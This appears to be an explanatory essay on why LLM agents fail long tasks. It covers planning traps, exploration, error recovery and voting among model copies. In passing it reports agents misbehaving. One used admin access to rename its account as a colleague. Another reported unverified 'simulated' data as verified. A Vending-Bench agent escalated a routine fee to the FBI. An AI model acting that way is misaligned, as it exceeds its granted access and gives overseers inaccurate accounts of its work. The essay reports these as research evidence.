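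Suppose an agent has to find the birthplace of a film's director by following links in a database. From the film's entry, it can follow "filming location" or "director". Because the answer is a place, the agent scores "filming location" 0.7 for relevance and "director" only 0.4. A greedy agent follows the higher-scoring link to Rome and gets stuck, because no link leads from Rome to the director. If it had looked one link further, it would have seen that "director" leads to a person whose entry lists a birthplace.

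Wang and colleagues prove that traps like this can make a greedy agent miss an arbitrarily large reward. If the agent prefers one action to another, someone can construct an environment in which the preferred action leads to a dead end worth nothing, while the other leads, one step later, to a reward of any size they choose.

Beam search keeps several partial paths open instead of one, but it has the same weakness if it ranks them by the same scores. Suppose it keeps the best eight. If nine links from the film's entry look more relevant than "director", the search drops "director" at the first step and never follows it.

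Looking one step beyond each action is enough to avoid the trap in the film example. However, other traps can lie beyond the agent's view. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, there is an environment in which it misses out on at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 100-step task, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss 24 such rewards, and one that looks nine steps ahead can miss nine.

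These theorems describe worst cases, so they don't show how often real tasks contain traps. They also allow for cases where the agent's scores don't predict later outcomes at all. A strong chess player's first impression of a move already reflects where such moves tend to lead, and a language model's preferences may do the same. A model can also use its written reasoning to work out what each action would cause before it takes one. Only experiments can show how greedy a given agent is.

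### Forcing the first move

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on questions like the one about the film, using Freebase, a large database of facts. Most answers were one to four links away. Each question came with a part of the database guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't cause a failure. In the main diagnosis, the agent used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

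The researchers compared greedy choice and beam search with two-step lookahead and their own method, FLARE. Before each move, FLARE simulates 16 possible futures of up to three steps. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole, and FLARE credits that score to the actions along the path. The agent then takes the best first action and plans again from its new position.

An action counted as a trap if it ranked near the top on the local score but made the answer unreachable or much further away.

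| Strategy | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Two-step lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

The researchers also forced the agent's first move. When that move was correct, all the strategies they compared did equally well, and when it was a trap, all of them failed. They describe this result only in words, but it comes close to meeting the test for a planning deficit, because the greedy agent chose a trap on more than half of the questions and did as well as the others once its first move was correct.

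The result is weaker than it sounds, though. When the answer is only a few links away, the first move is a large part of the task, and the experiment didn't control for this. The researchers also picked the traps partly for their high scores, so a greedy agent was likely to choose them often. Beam search chose traps more often than greedy choice did, yet it answered more questions correctly, so the trap rate alone doesn't predict failure.

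On the harder of the two question sets used for the diagnosis, FLARE raised average accuracy across four models and two scaffolds from 60% with greedy choice to 72%. LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE matched a greedy agent built on the much stronger GPT-4o in one scaffold and beat it in the other (74% to 69%). A smaller share of the remaining failures were early wrong turns, and a larger share were loops or stopping too soon.

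A database suits lookahead because the agent can see where every link leads. In a live terminal or on a website, an agent usually has to predict what an action will do, so its lookahead depends on the accuracy of its world model. Wang and colleagues also tried FLARE on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where it raised an agent's success rate from 61% to 78%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77%, and a one-point gap is not meaningful on 200 tasks. Training can apparently provide much of the benefit of explicit search.

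Older planning tests also suggest that newer models are less short-sighted. In classical planning, the planner receives a complete description of the starting position, the goal and the effect of every action. PlanBench (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) adapted such problems for language models, including Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98%, but only 53% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many competition problems as LAMA, an established planning program, though disguised names still lowered its score. These tests are now mostly of historical interest for strong models, and they were never a good imitation of an agent's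 work, because agents don't receive a complete description of what their actions will do.

### Planning failures on lengthened tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* labels failures rather than testing their causes through interventions. Its benchmark, HORIZON, makes tasks longer in stages by inserting steps or joining several tasks together. The researchers ran agents built on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and a language model sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors accounted for 95% of failures on robot-arm tasks, 79% on database tasks, 75% on web tasks and 37% on operating-system tasks.

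The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their published breakdowns don't show this, because they divide failures by task type and model, not by length. The shortest web and operating-system tasks would also provide little basis for comparison. The researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved, so most of its failures were bound to come from the lengthened versions.

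The mix of failures also depends on the model. Memory failures made up 18% of the GPT agent's failures but 2% of the Claude agent's. The Claude agent more often failed to notice or cope with changes in its environment (33%). These figures need some caution because one chart labels the models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicts the text.

The 95% figure for robot-arm tasks is largely a result of the test's design. The agent wrote its whole plan in advance, as a list of simple commands such as "grasp" and "release", and the simulator then carried it out. The agent couldn't react to anything that happened, so little besides the plan could fail. Still, the agent made real planning errors. In one run, it planned for the arm to grasp a cube and then go to pick up another without releasing the first.

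### Exploration failures

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *ODYSSEYARENA*, a study of environments with hidden rules. In 47 failed runs by an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, they found poor exploration in 38, memory problems in 27, repetition of failed actions in 13, and an inability to plan in only two. A run could have more than one of these problems.

In the Turn On Lights environment, the agent has to switch on a set of lights. Each light responds only if the other lights meet a hidden condition; otherwise, the agent learns only that its action failed. Suppose light 3 works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that switches on light 2 and then succeeds with light 3 may conclude that it needed only light 2. If light 1 is on later, light 3 won't respond and the agent won't know why. It could have found the full rule by changing one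 light at a time.

Some of the disagreement with HORIZON comes from different definitions. HORIZON counts a wrong action as a planning error even if the plan behind it was sound, so a syntax error or a wrong command option can qualify. TRAVERSE classed an invalid command as a faulty action. HORIZON has no category for poor exploration, so the mistake about light 3 would probably count as a false assumption or a planning error. Xu and colleagues say an agent explores poorly if it settles early on a bad strategy without testing alternatives, which Wang and colleagues would probably call a planning failure.

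The two studies also count causes differently. HORIZON's charts give each failed run one label, although its researchers say that several causes can be present at once, whereas Xu and colleagues gave 80 labels to 47 runs. In the worked examples, HORIZON's researchers chose the cause closest to the point where the run went wrong. If the language model that labelled the other runs did the same, this would help explain why a build-up of earlier errors is blamed for only 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. Two experts who labelled 40 runs using the same definitions agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61).

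The tasks and models also differ, and hidden rules make exploration more important. The two counts therefore conflict less than they seem to, and neither is a good estimate of how often agents in general fail because they can't plan.

### Supplying the hidden rules

Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on labels, in which they told the agents the hidden rules and measured how much their performance improved. Besides Turn On Lights, the environments included Repo System, where the agent has to install compatible versions of software packages, and Energy Dispatch, where it has to run a power grid for 120 days. In Energy Dispatch, wind and solar output follow hidden cycles of 15 to 25 days, and three bad days in a row end the run.

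The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The researchers ran the agent four times on each of 30 tasks per environment without the rules, and apparently once per task with them. The fourth column gives the pass@4 expected if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

| Environment | Success on one run | Pass@4 | Pass@4 with equal chances | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
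| Turn On Lights | 44% | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| Repo System | 66% | 80% | 99% | 97% |
| Energy Dispatch | 30% | 37% | 76% | 17% |

In Turn On Lights, giving the agent the rules removed every failure, so it could plan well enough once it knew how the lights worked. GPT-5 also went from 28% to 100%. But Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, rose only from 7% to 33%, so it had trouble both finding the rules and using them.

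Many of Gemini's failures in Turn On Lights were intermittent. It failed seven of the 30 tasks every time, but it had mixed results on at least 16. Xu and colleagues examined those 16 and attributed most of the variation to unstable exploration, with lucky guesses explaining only two. An agent that doesn't test its ideas systematically depends on which actions it happens to try, and it may try more informative ones in a new run. A gap in how an agent builds its world model can therefore cause failures that often disappear on a retry.

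In Energy Dispatch, failures kept returning on the same tasks. Gemini never solved 19 of the 30 tasks, but succeeded in 36 of its 44 runs on the other 11. Knowing the rules didn't help. The success rate fell from 30% to 17%, though with 30 tasks that drop could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is discovering how the environment works, because strong models do almost perfectly once they know the rules. That holds for Turn On Lights, and mostly for Repo System, but not for Energy Dispatch, where the agent may have been unable to balance cost, supply, carbon emissions and stability over 120 days even when it knew the rules. That would be closer to a planning deficit. The task is also hard for people, who succeeded on only 25% of their attempts.

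The scaffold may also have caused some of the failures. To save space, it kept the agent's past actions and their results but deleted its earlier reasoning, so an agent that worked out a rule at step 20 had to work it out again at step 21 from the list of results. Some of what Xu and colleagues call poor exploration or weak memory might disappear if the agent could keep notes.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

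ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, has changed fastest. It consists of small games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the agent has to explore, form a model of the game, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the designers wanted the scoring to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that an agent finished half the games.

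People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold that the foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% in a different scaffold, which had context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

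*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, took language models' poor results on interactive tests as a sign of fundamental gaps in their ability to explore. The gaps were real at the time, but they no longer look fundamental, because new models raised the score from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. Some of that gain may come from training on similar games, since the benchmark's designers warn that developers' training data tends to become more like a test over time. But if such training can close a gap, the gap is not a permanent limit of language models.

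The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% can't come from the model, because both scores belong to GPT-6 Astra. Its main problem in the standard scaffold was probably that it had no good way to keep track of what it had already learned. An evaluator who saw only the standard result might have concluded that the model understood the games poorly, and more runs in the same scaffold wouldn't have corrected that.

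Signs of this appeared before the full release. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that kept a graph of the states it had visited and systematically explored untried actions. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six preview games, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. The number of levels solved is not comparable with the later scores, but the result shows that a program that keeps careful records can solve many levels that those agents did not.

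A deficit can recur on every retry and still disappear with a better scaffold or a newer model. To find out whether the model itself causes the deficit, an evaluator has to change the scaffold, for example by adding a notebook, a search procedure or clearer instructions, and run the agent again.

Other deficits are common to many models. All 13 agents in DMAIC-Bench made the same error on the electronics line, so switching between them would not have helped on a first attempt. The causes of such errors may still differ between agents, since the added instruction that helped GPT-6 Astra did not help DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

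## Why agents rarely notice and undo their mistakes

An agent can still finish its task after making a mistake if it finds and fixes the mistake in time. But it may not act on the evidence it has. In DMAIC-Bench, agents often recorded a failed check correctly and then carried on as if the process had passed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory, then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after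 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

To recover, the agent would have had to get through five stages.

| Stage | In this run | How an agent can fail at it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the error appears | Two of the results the agent received showed it | The error stays hidden until the run ends |
| The agent reads the evidence | It flagged neither result | It overlooks the evidence or explains it away |
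| It traces the evidence to a cause | It needed to connect the silence with the wrong recipient and the renamed account | It blames something else, such as a slow colleague |
| It restores the damaged state | It needed to change the name back and tell the recipient to ignore the message | It corrects its own notes but leaves the account renamed |
| It changes the plan | It needed to look up the real Alex Turner | It makes the same mistake again |

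An agent that is fairly good at every stage of recovery can still be poor at recovery overall. If it succeeds at each of the five stages 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Reloading an earlier copy of the agent's memory would not have been enough here either, because the account would still have its new name.

### Evidence that agents ignored

Wang, Wen and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The renamed account is not among them. For each run, they recorded the earliest mistake whose consequences lasted until the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, this mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the mistake and its visible result was 67% of the run.

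In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents did not act on it in 88% of those cases. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept its false belief, so it fell into the same loop in a different form.

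That zero is less striking than it sounds, because every run in the sample had failed and the researchers recorded only mistakes whose effects lasted to the end. A mistake that an agent fully repaired would not have been recorded. Agents did repair some mistakes. In 11 runs, the recorded mistake came later than the step that human annotators had called decisive, mostly because the agents had fixed the earlier error and then made a different one that led to failure. The study is good evidence of how unrepaired mistakes persist, but it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes.

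The researchers also judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule about when to stop, and they expect a restarted agent to repeat it. They didn't rerun any agents to check. A language model may produce a different plan the second time, so some of those 56 mistakes were probably random slips.

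Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and nobody has yet measured how much human annotators would agree with it. The starting points it marked fell within one step of the existing human labels in 59% of the 88 runs. Most of the runs come from two older systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. In all but one of these, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. These 26 runs provide little evidence about recovery, because the agents had no chance to recover after the crash.

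### Errors with and without a warning

Agents are much better at noticing errors that come with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately broke the tools of agents built on six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The 24 tasks included booking travel, trading and managing files. In each faulty run, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter or returned a wrong value in the right format.

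Agents reported a problem in 91% of trials where the tool reported an error and in 59% of trials where it returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the call had succeeded, so the 59% probably includes some false alarms. To spot a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as a fuel tank's capacity when the reported fuel level exceeds it.

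Kraishan told one pair of models to check after every call that the result was what they expected, but this made no difference. Reasoning models also had no advantage over ordinary models from the same families. They noticed problems less often (by 9 percentage points), changed their next action more often (by 10 points) and recovered about equally often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so the results may not hold more widely. The measure also misses cases where an agent noticed a problem but didn't mention it.

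In longer tasks, evidence of a mistake may appear too late to be of much use. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs in which agents used several desktop applications. Errors came to light a median of 17 steps after the mistake. In 60% of the runs where the error became explicit at all, this happened only at the final step. In one run, Kimi K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, and the error surfaced at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

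### From noticing to repairing

Early research on self-correction asked models to check their own answers. Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) split the task into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. The experiment used 346 wrong answers that three models, now long out of date, had given to school mathematics problems.

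GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong answers but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku detected just 10% but corrected 29%. A model can correct an answer without detecting the error because, when asked to check its work, it may solve the problem again and get it right. Undoing a mistake is harder for an agent, since solving the problem again doesn't restore a file it has overwritten.

Li also gave each model its own guess about where the error was. This lowered the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because the guesses were often wrong. DeepSeek improved from five corrections to eight out of 30. These numbers are too small to show an effect either way, but they contradict Li's claim that the guesses hurt all three models.

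Hu and colleagues tested much newer models on errors with lasting effects. They put each agent back into its own failed runs at six points, between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, and gave it up to 100 more steps. Experts had first fixed any unrelated earlier errors. The agent saw the history of the run but got no warning that anything was wrong. The table gives the range of results across the six points.

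| Agent | Ordinary tasks solved from a fresh start | Inherited errors noticed | Full recovery in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 16–32% | 19–26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 19–44% | 0–8% |
| Kimi K3 | 67% | 8–19% | 7–23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9% | 14–26% | 0–1% |

Comparing recovery with fresh starts exaggerates the recovery problem. The ordinary tasks are shorter, since the longer workflows typically join three of them, and the recovery test includes only workflows the agent had already failed. Claude's figures also seem to come from very small samples (its best recovery score, 7.7%, is one in 13), so their variation may be due to chance.

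Noticing the error helped little. Averaged over six agents, 15.6% of runs passed when the agent recognised a problem and 12.2% when it didn't. These rates must be based on a looser criterion than the table's, because a single-run pass rate can't exceed the rate for at least one pass in three, but the gap is still small. Agents often identified a problem but left the damaged data unchanged or repaired only part of it.

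Agents may struggle to undo mistakes partly because they have trouble tracing the cause. The agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots. Between 20 and 25 steps after the mistake, when the screenshot that showed it dropped out of view, GPT-5.5 noticed more errors (from 16% to 21%) but recovered from fewer (from 26% to 19%). Hu and colleagues suggest that by then the consequences were easier to see but the cause was harder to work out.

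An attempted repair can also do new damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite UndoBench, a recovery benchmark in which simply retrying an action whose confirmation was lost duplicated the action's external effects in 53% of trials.

### Long runs that derail

Small misunderstandings have ruined whole runs in long simulations. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order stock, fill the machine and set prices. Each model made five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but in one run it sold nothing.

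The derailed runs usually began when the agent read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. Its attempt to stock the machine then failed. It could have waited or checked the inventory again. Instead, one Claude agent declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. An agent built on o3-mini also derailed after misjudging a delivery. Later in that run, it began describing its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

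Some runs did recover. An agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash announced early on that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed that it was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these collapses. Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the two dates were only weakly correlated (0.17). *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" to mean a change from coherent but wrong behaviour to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It proposes detecting meltdowns from the entropy of recent tool calls, a measure of how varied they are. This might catch a loop, but it wouldn't identify the false belief that caused it.

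The original results are now out of date. In Andon Labs' harder successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the business for a simulated year, and suppliers may be dishonest, deliver late or close down. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on an earlier model, GPT-5.1, which paid a supplier before it had the order details and then found that the supplier had gone out of business.

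GPT-6 Astra now leads with an average final balance of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094). Even if those margins are standard errors, none of the five runs can lie more than four standard errors from the average, so Astra's worst run must have ended above $11,000 and Opus 5's above $2,800. Unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither agent had a run that collapsed completely, but a high balance doesn't rule out many smaller mistakes that the agent never repaired.

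### Is weak recovery a systematic deficit?

A random slip needn't ruin a run if the agent can repair it. If the agent can't, a chance error becomes a lasting failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is sound, carrying an error, or lost. At each step:

- a sound run picks up an error with probability q
- a run carrying an error becomes sound again with probability r
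- a run carrying an error is lost for good with probability b

In their example, q is 3% and b is 5%. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and half of those carry an error. If r is 25%, about 60% survive, because the agent repairs five in six of its errors, or r/(r + b), before they become fatal. The numbers are invented, but they show that recovery can matter as much as avoiding errors.

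The best evidence that weak recovery is systematic comes from restarting agents after the same mistake. At GPT-5.5's most successful takeover point in CUA-Recovery, all three continuations failed from about 75% of the starting states, so failure was fairly predictable after the first mistake, even though that mistake may have been bad luck. If every state were equally hard, a 75% rate would mean that each continuation had only a 9% chance of success.

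Training results also suggest that recovery is a separate skill. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 examples of runs that went wrong and then recovered, which raised the share of inherited errors it detected from 20% to 35%. The same amount of training on successful runs raised it to 24%. Even after the recovery training, the model fully recovered from at most 5% of its own failures, regardless of the point at which it took over the run.

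In Kraishan's tests, by contrast, agents could usually cope with a single fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value matched a fault-free run about 60% of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Only the loss of a tool made a clear difference, lowering the figure to 40%. But the faults didn't damage the environment, so the agents had nothing to restore. A wrong value also didn't count against an agent that merely passed it on to the user.

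Agents can also fail to recover because they lack feedback rather than ability. In TRAVERSE, agents recovered far more often in software tasks, where tests expose errors, than in terminal tasks. A scaffold that discards old screenshots may likewise hide the cause of an error from a model that could have understood it.

Weak recovery looks like a systematic deficit when errors are silent and leave lasting damage, but much less so when a tool reports the error and the agent can simply try again. Whether it causes repeated failures on the same task depends on how often runs contain a mistake that needs repair. A fresh run of a short task will often avoid such mistakes, but nearly every run of a long task will contain one. An agent that can't recover will therefore keep failing long tasks, even if each failure starts with a different random slip.

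## When voting among copies removes errors

An agent that can't repair its own mistakes can still finish a long task if the scaffold catches each slip before later steps build on it. The scaffold can do this by running several copies of the agent on the same step and keeping the majority answer. Copies that slip at random rarely make the same slip, so the majority answer is usually correct.

### A million moves without an error

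Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and their system, MAKER, made all of them correctly.

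MAKER uses fresh copies of a language model for each move. Each copy gets a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It gets no other history, so it has no earlier mistakes to imitate. MAKER collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next set of copies.

MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. In the main run, about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. Copies that wrote such long answers had usually become confused early on and kept going over the same reasoning.

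The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Three votes per move required at least 3.1 million answers. The researchers had estimated costs for several models in advance, and choosing this one saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the solving strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the copy should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Models often suggest this strategy themselves, and a short program could carry it out perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge, but they wanted to test execution alone. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes MAKER as executing a known plan and leaves planning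 for later research.

### What a lead of a few votes achieves

Suppose a step has two candidate answers and each copy independently gives the correct one with probability p. If the system waits until one answer leads by k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is because swapping every vote in a sequence where the correct answer wins produces a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has exactly k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. Each additional vote of required lead therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99.

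A lead of three votes then gives odds of about 970,000 to one that a step is correct. Over a million steps, the system would still make about one error on average, and it would complete the whole task only 36% of the time. A lead of four gives odds of 96 million to one and completes the task 99% of the time. It requires about one extra vote per step.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but it depends heavily on p, the chance that a copy is right on a given step. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, copies that are right 99% of the time need a lead of four votes and cast about four votes per step. Copies that are right 90% of the time need a lead of eight and cast about ten votes per step. At 60%, they need a lead of 42 and cast about 210.

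The calculation also explains why MAKER splits the task so finely. If a copy with p = 0.99 had to write a thousand moves at once, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the system would need several such attempts to match exactly. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the whole task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with single moves.

### Steps where most copies are wrong

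These figures hold only if the copies are right more often than wrong at every step. Suppose instead that p is 0.99 at most steps but 0.4 at one step in a thousand.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong result where p = 0.99 | Success over a million such steps | Chance of a right result where p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single copy) | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 31% |
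| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 16% |

A task of a million steps would contain about a thousand of the harder steps, so it would almost certainly fail. Longer voting would make failure at those steps more certain. The average accuracy per step would still be 98.9%, so an evaluator who measured only the average would expect a lead of four to be enough.

Step 10,241 took MAKER 18 votes, far more than any other step. The correct move put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Some copies read the list of disks on another peg from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk, disk 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the resulting position in two ways, which split their votes between two candidates. The correct answer eventually won and stayed ahead when the researchers drew more samples. A simple program that checked whether moves were legal would have rejected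 both wrong candidates immediately.

Other results also suggested that some steps were unusually hard. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole task. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed some of these excess double errors, which seems to have been the main benefit of discarding them.

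Testing a sample of steps in advance is unlikely to find a few bad ones. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. But if ten of the million steps had been bad, the sample would have missed all ten about 90% of the time. Long before language models, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming software failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. To confirm odds of 96 million to one directly, an experimenter would have to observe nearly 300 million votes without an error.

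Rewording the prompt for each copy might help if a particular arrangement of words or numbers confuses the model, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but it won't help if the model can't do the step.

### How many votes ten copies are worth

A common way to express the effect of shared errors is the effective number of voters. If n copies vote and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r, their average vote varies as much as the average of

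n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.3 therefore count as 2.7 voters. Adding more copies helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or 3.3 in this case.

For copies of one agent, r is the between-task share. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, this share was between 0.59 and 0.74 for the GPT-5 agent. Ten copies of that agent voting on whether they can complete a whole task would be equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.6 independent voters.

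The effective number of voters can mislead, though, because it describes how much the vote varies, while the result depends on which answer the agent gives most often on each question. If an agent is right 99% of the time on half of its questions and 60% of the time on the rest, the correlation between copies is 0.23, so the effective number can't exceed 4.3 however many copies vote. But the correct answer is the most common one on every question, so a large enough vote will almost always be right. If an agent is instead right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 10% of the time on the others, a large vote will make it almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, and its average accuracy will stay at 50%.

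### Programs written by different people

If copies of one model share too many errors, different models might share fewer. Software engineers had the same hope for human programmers when they proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output.

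In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. They then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference version.

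Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed together on two of those.

Some programmers made the same mistake because they misunderstood the problem in the same way. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so habits copied between students at the same university don't fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

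Voting would still have greatly reduced failures. Their published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on only about one. Part of the improvement comes from outvoting one poor program that caused half of all the failures.

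Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification and AI agents from five companies. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the results. The agents wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 21 of the programs failed the acceptance test. The table shows how many of the million inputs made two or more programs fail.

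| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs appear to have failed less often than the students', but their joint failures were about seven times the prediction in Python and about 70 times the prediction in the other two languages. The actual number of joint failures was almost identical in all three languages, which suggests that largely the same inputs caused them. Changing the programming language evidently did little to make the errors independent. The specification, which was the same throughout, may have caused some of the shared mistakes.

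### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

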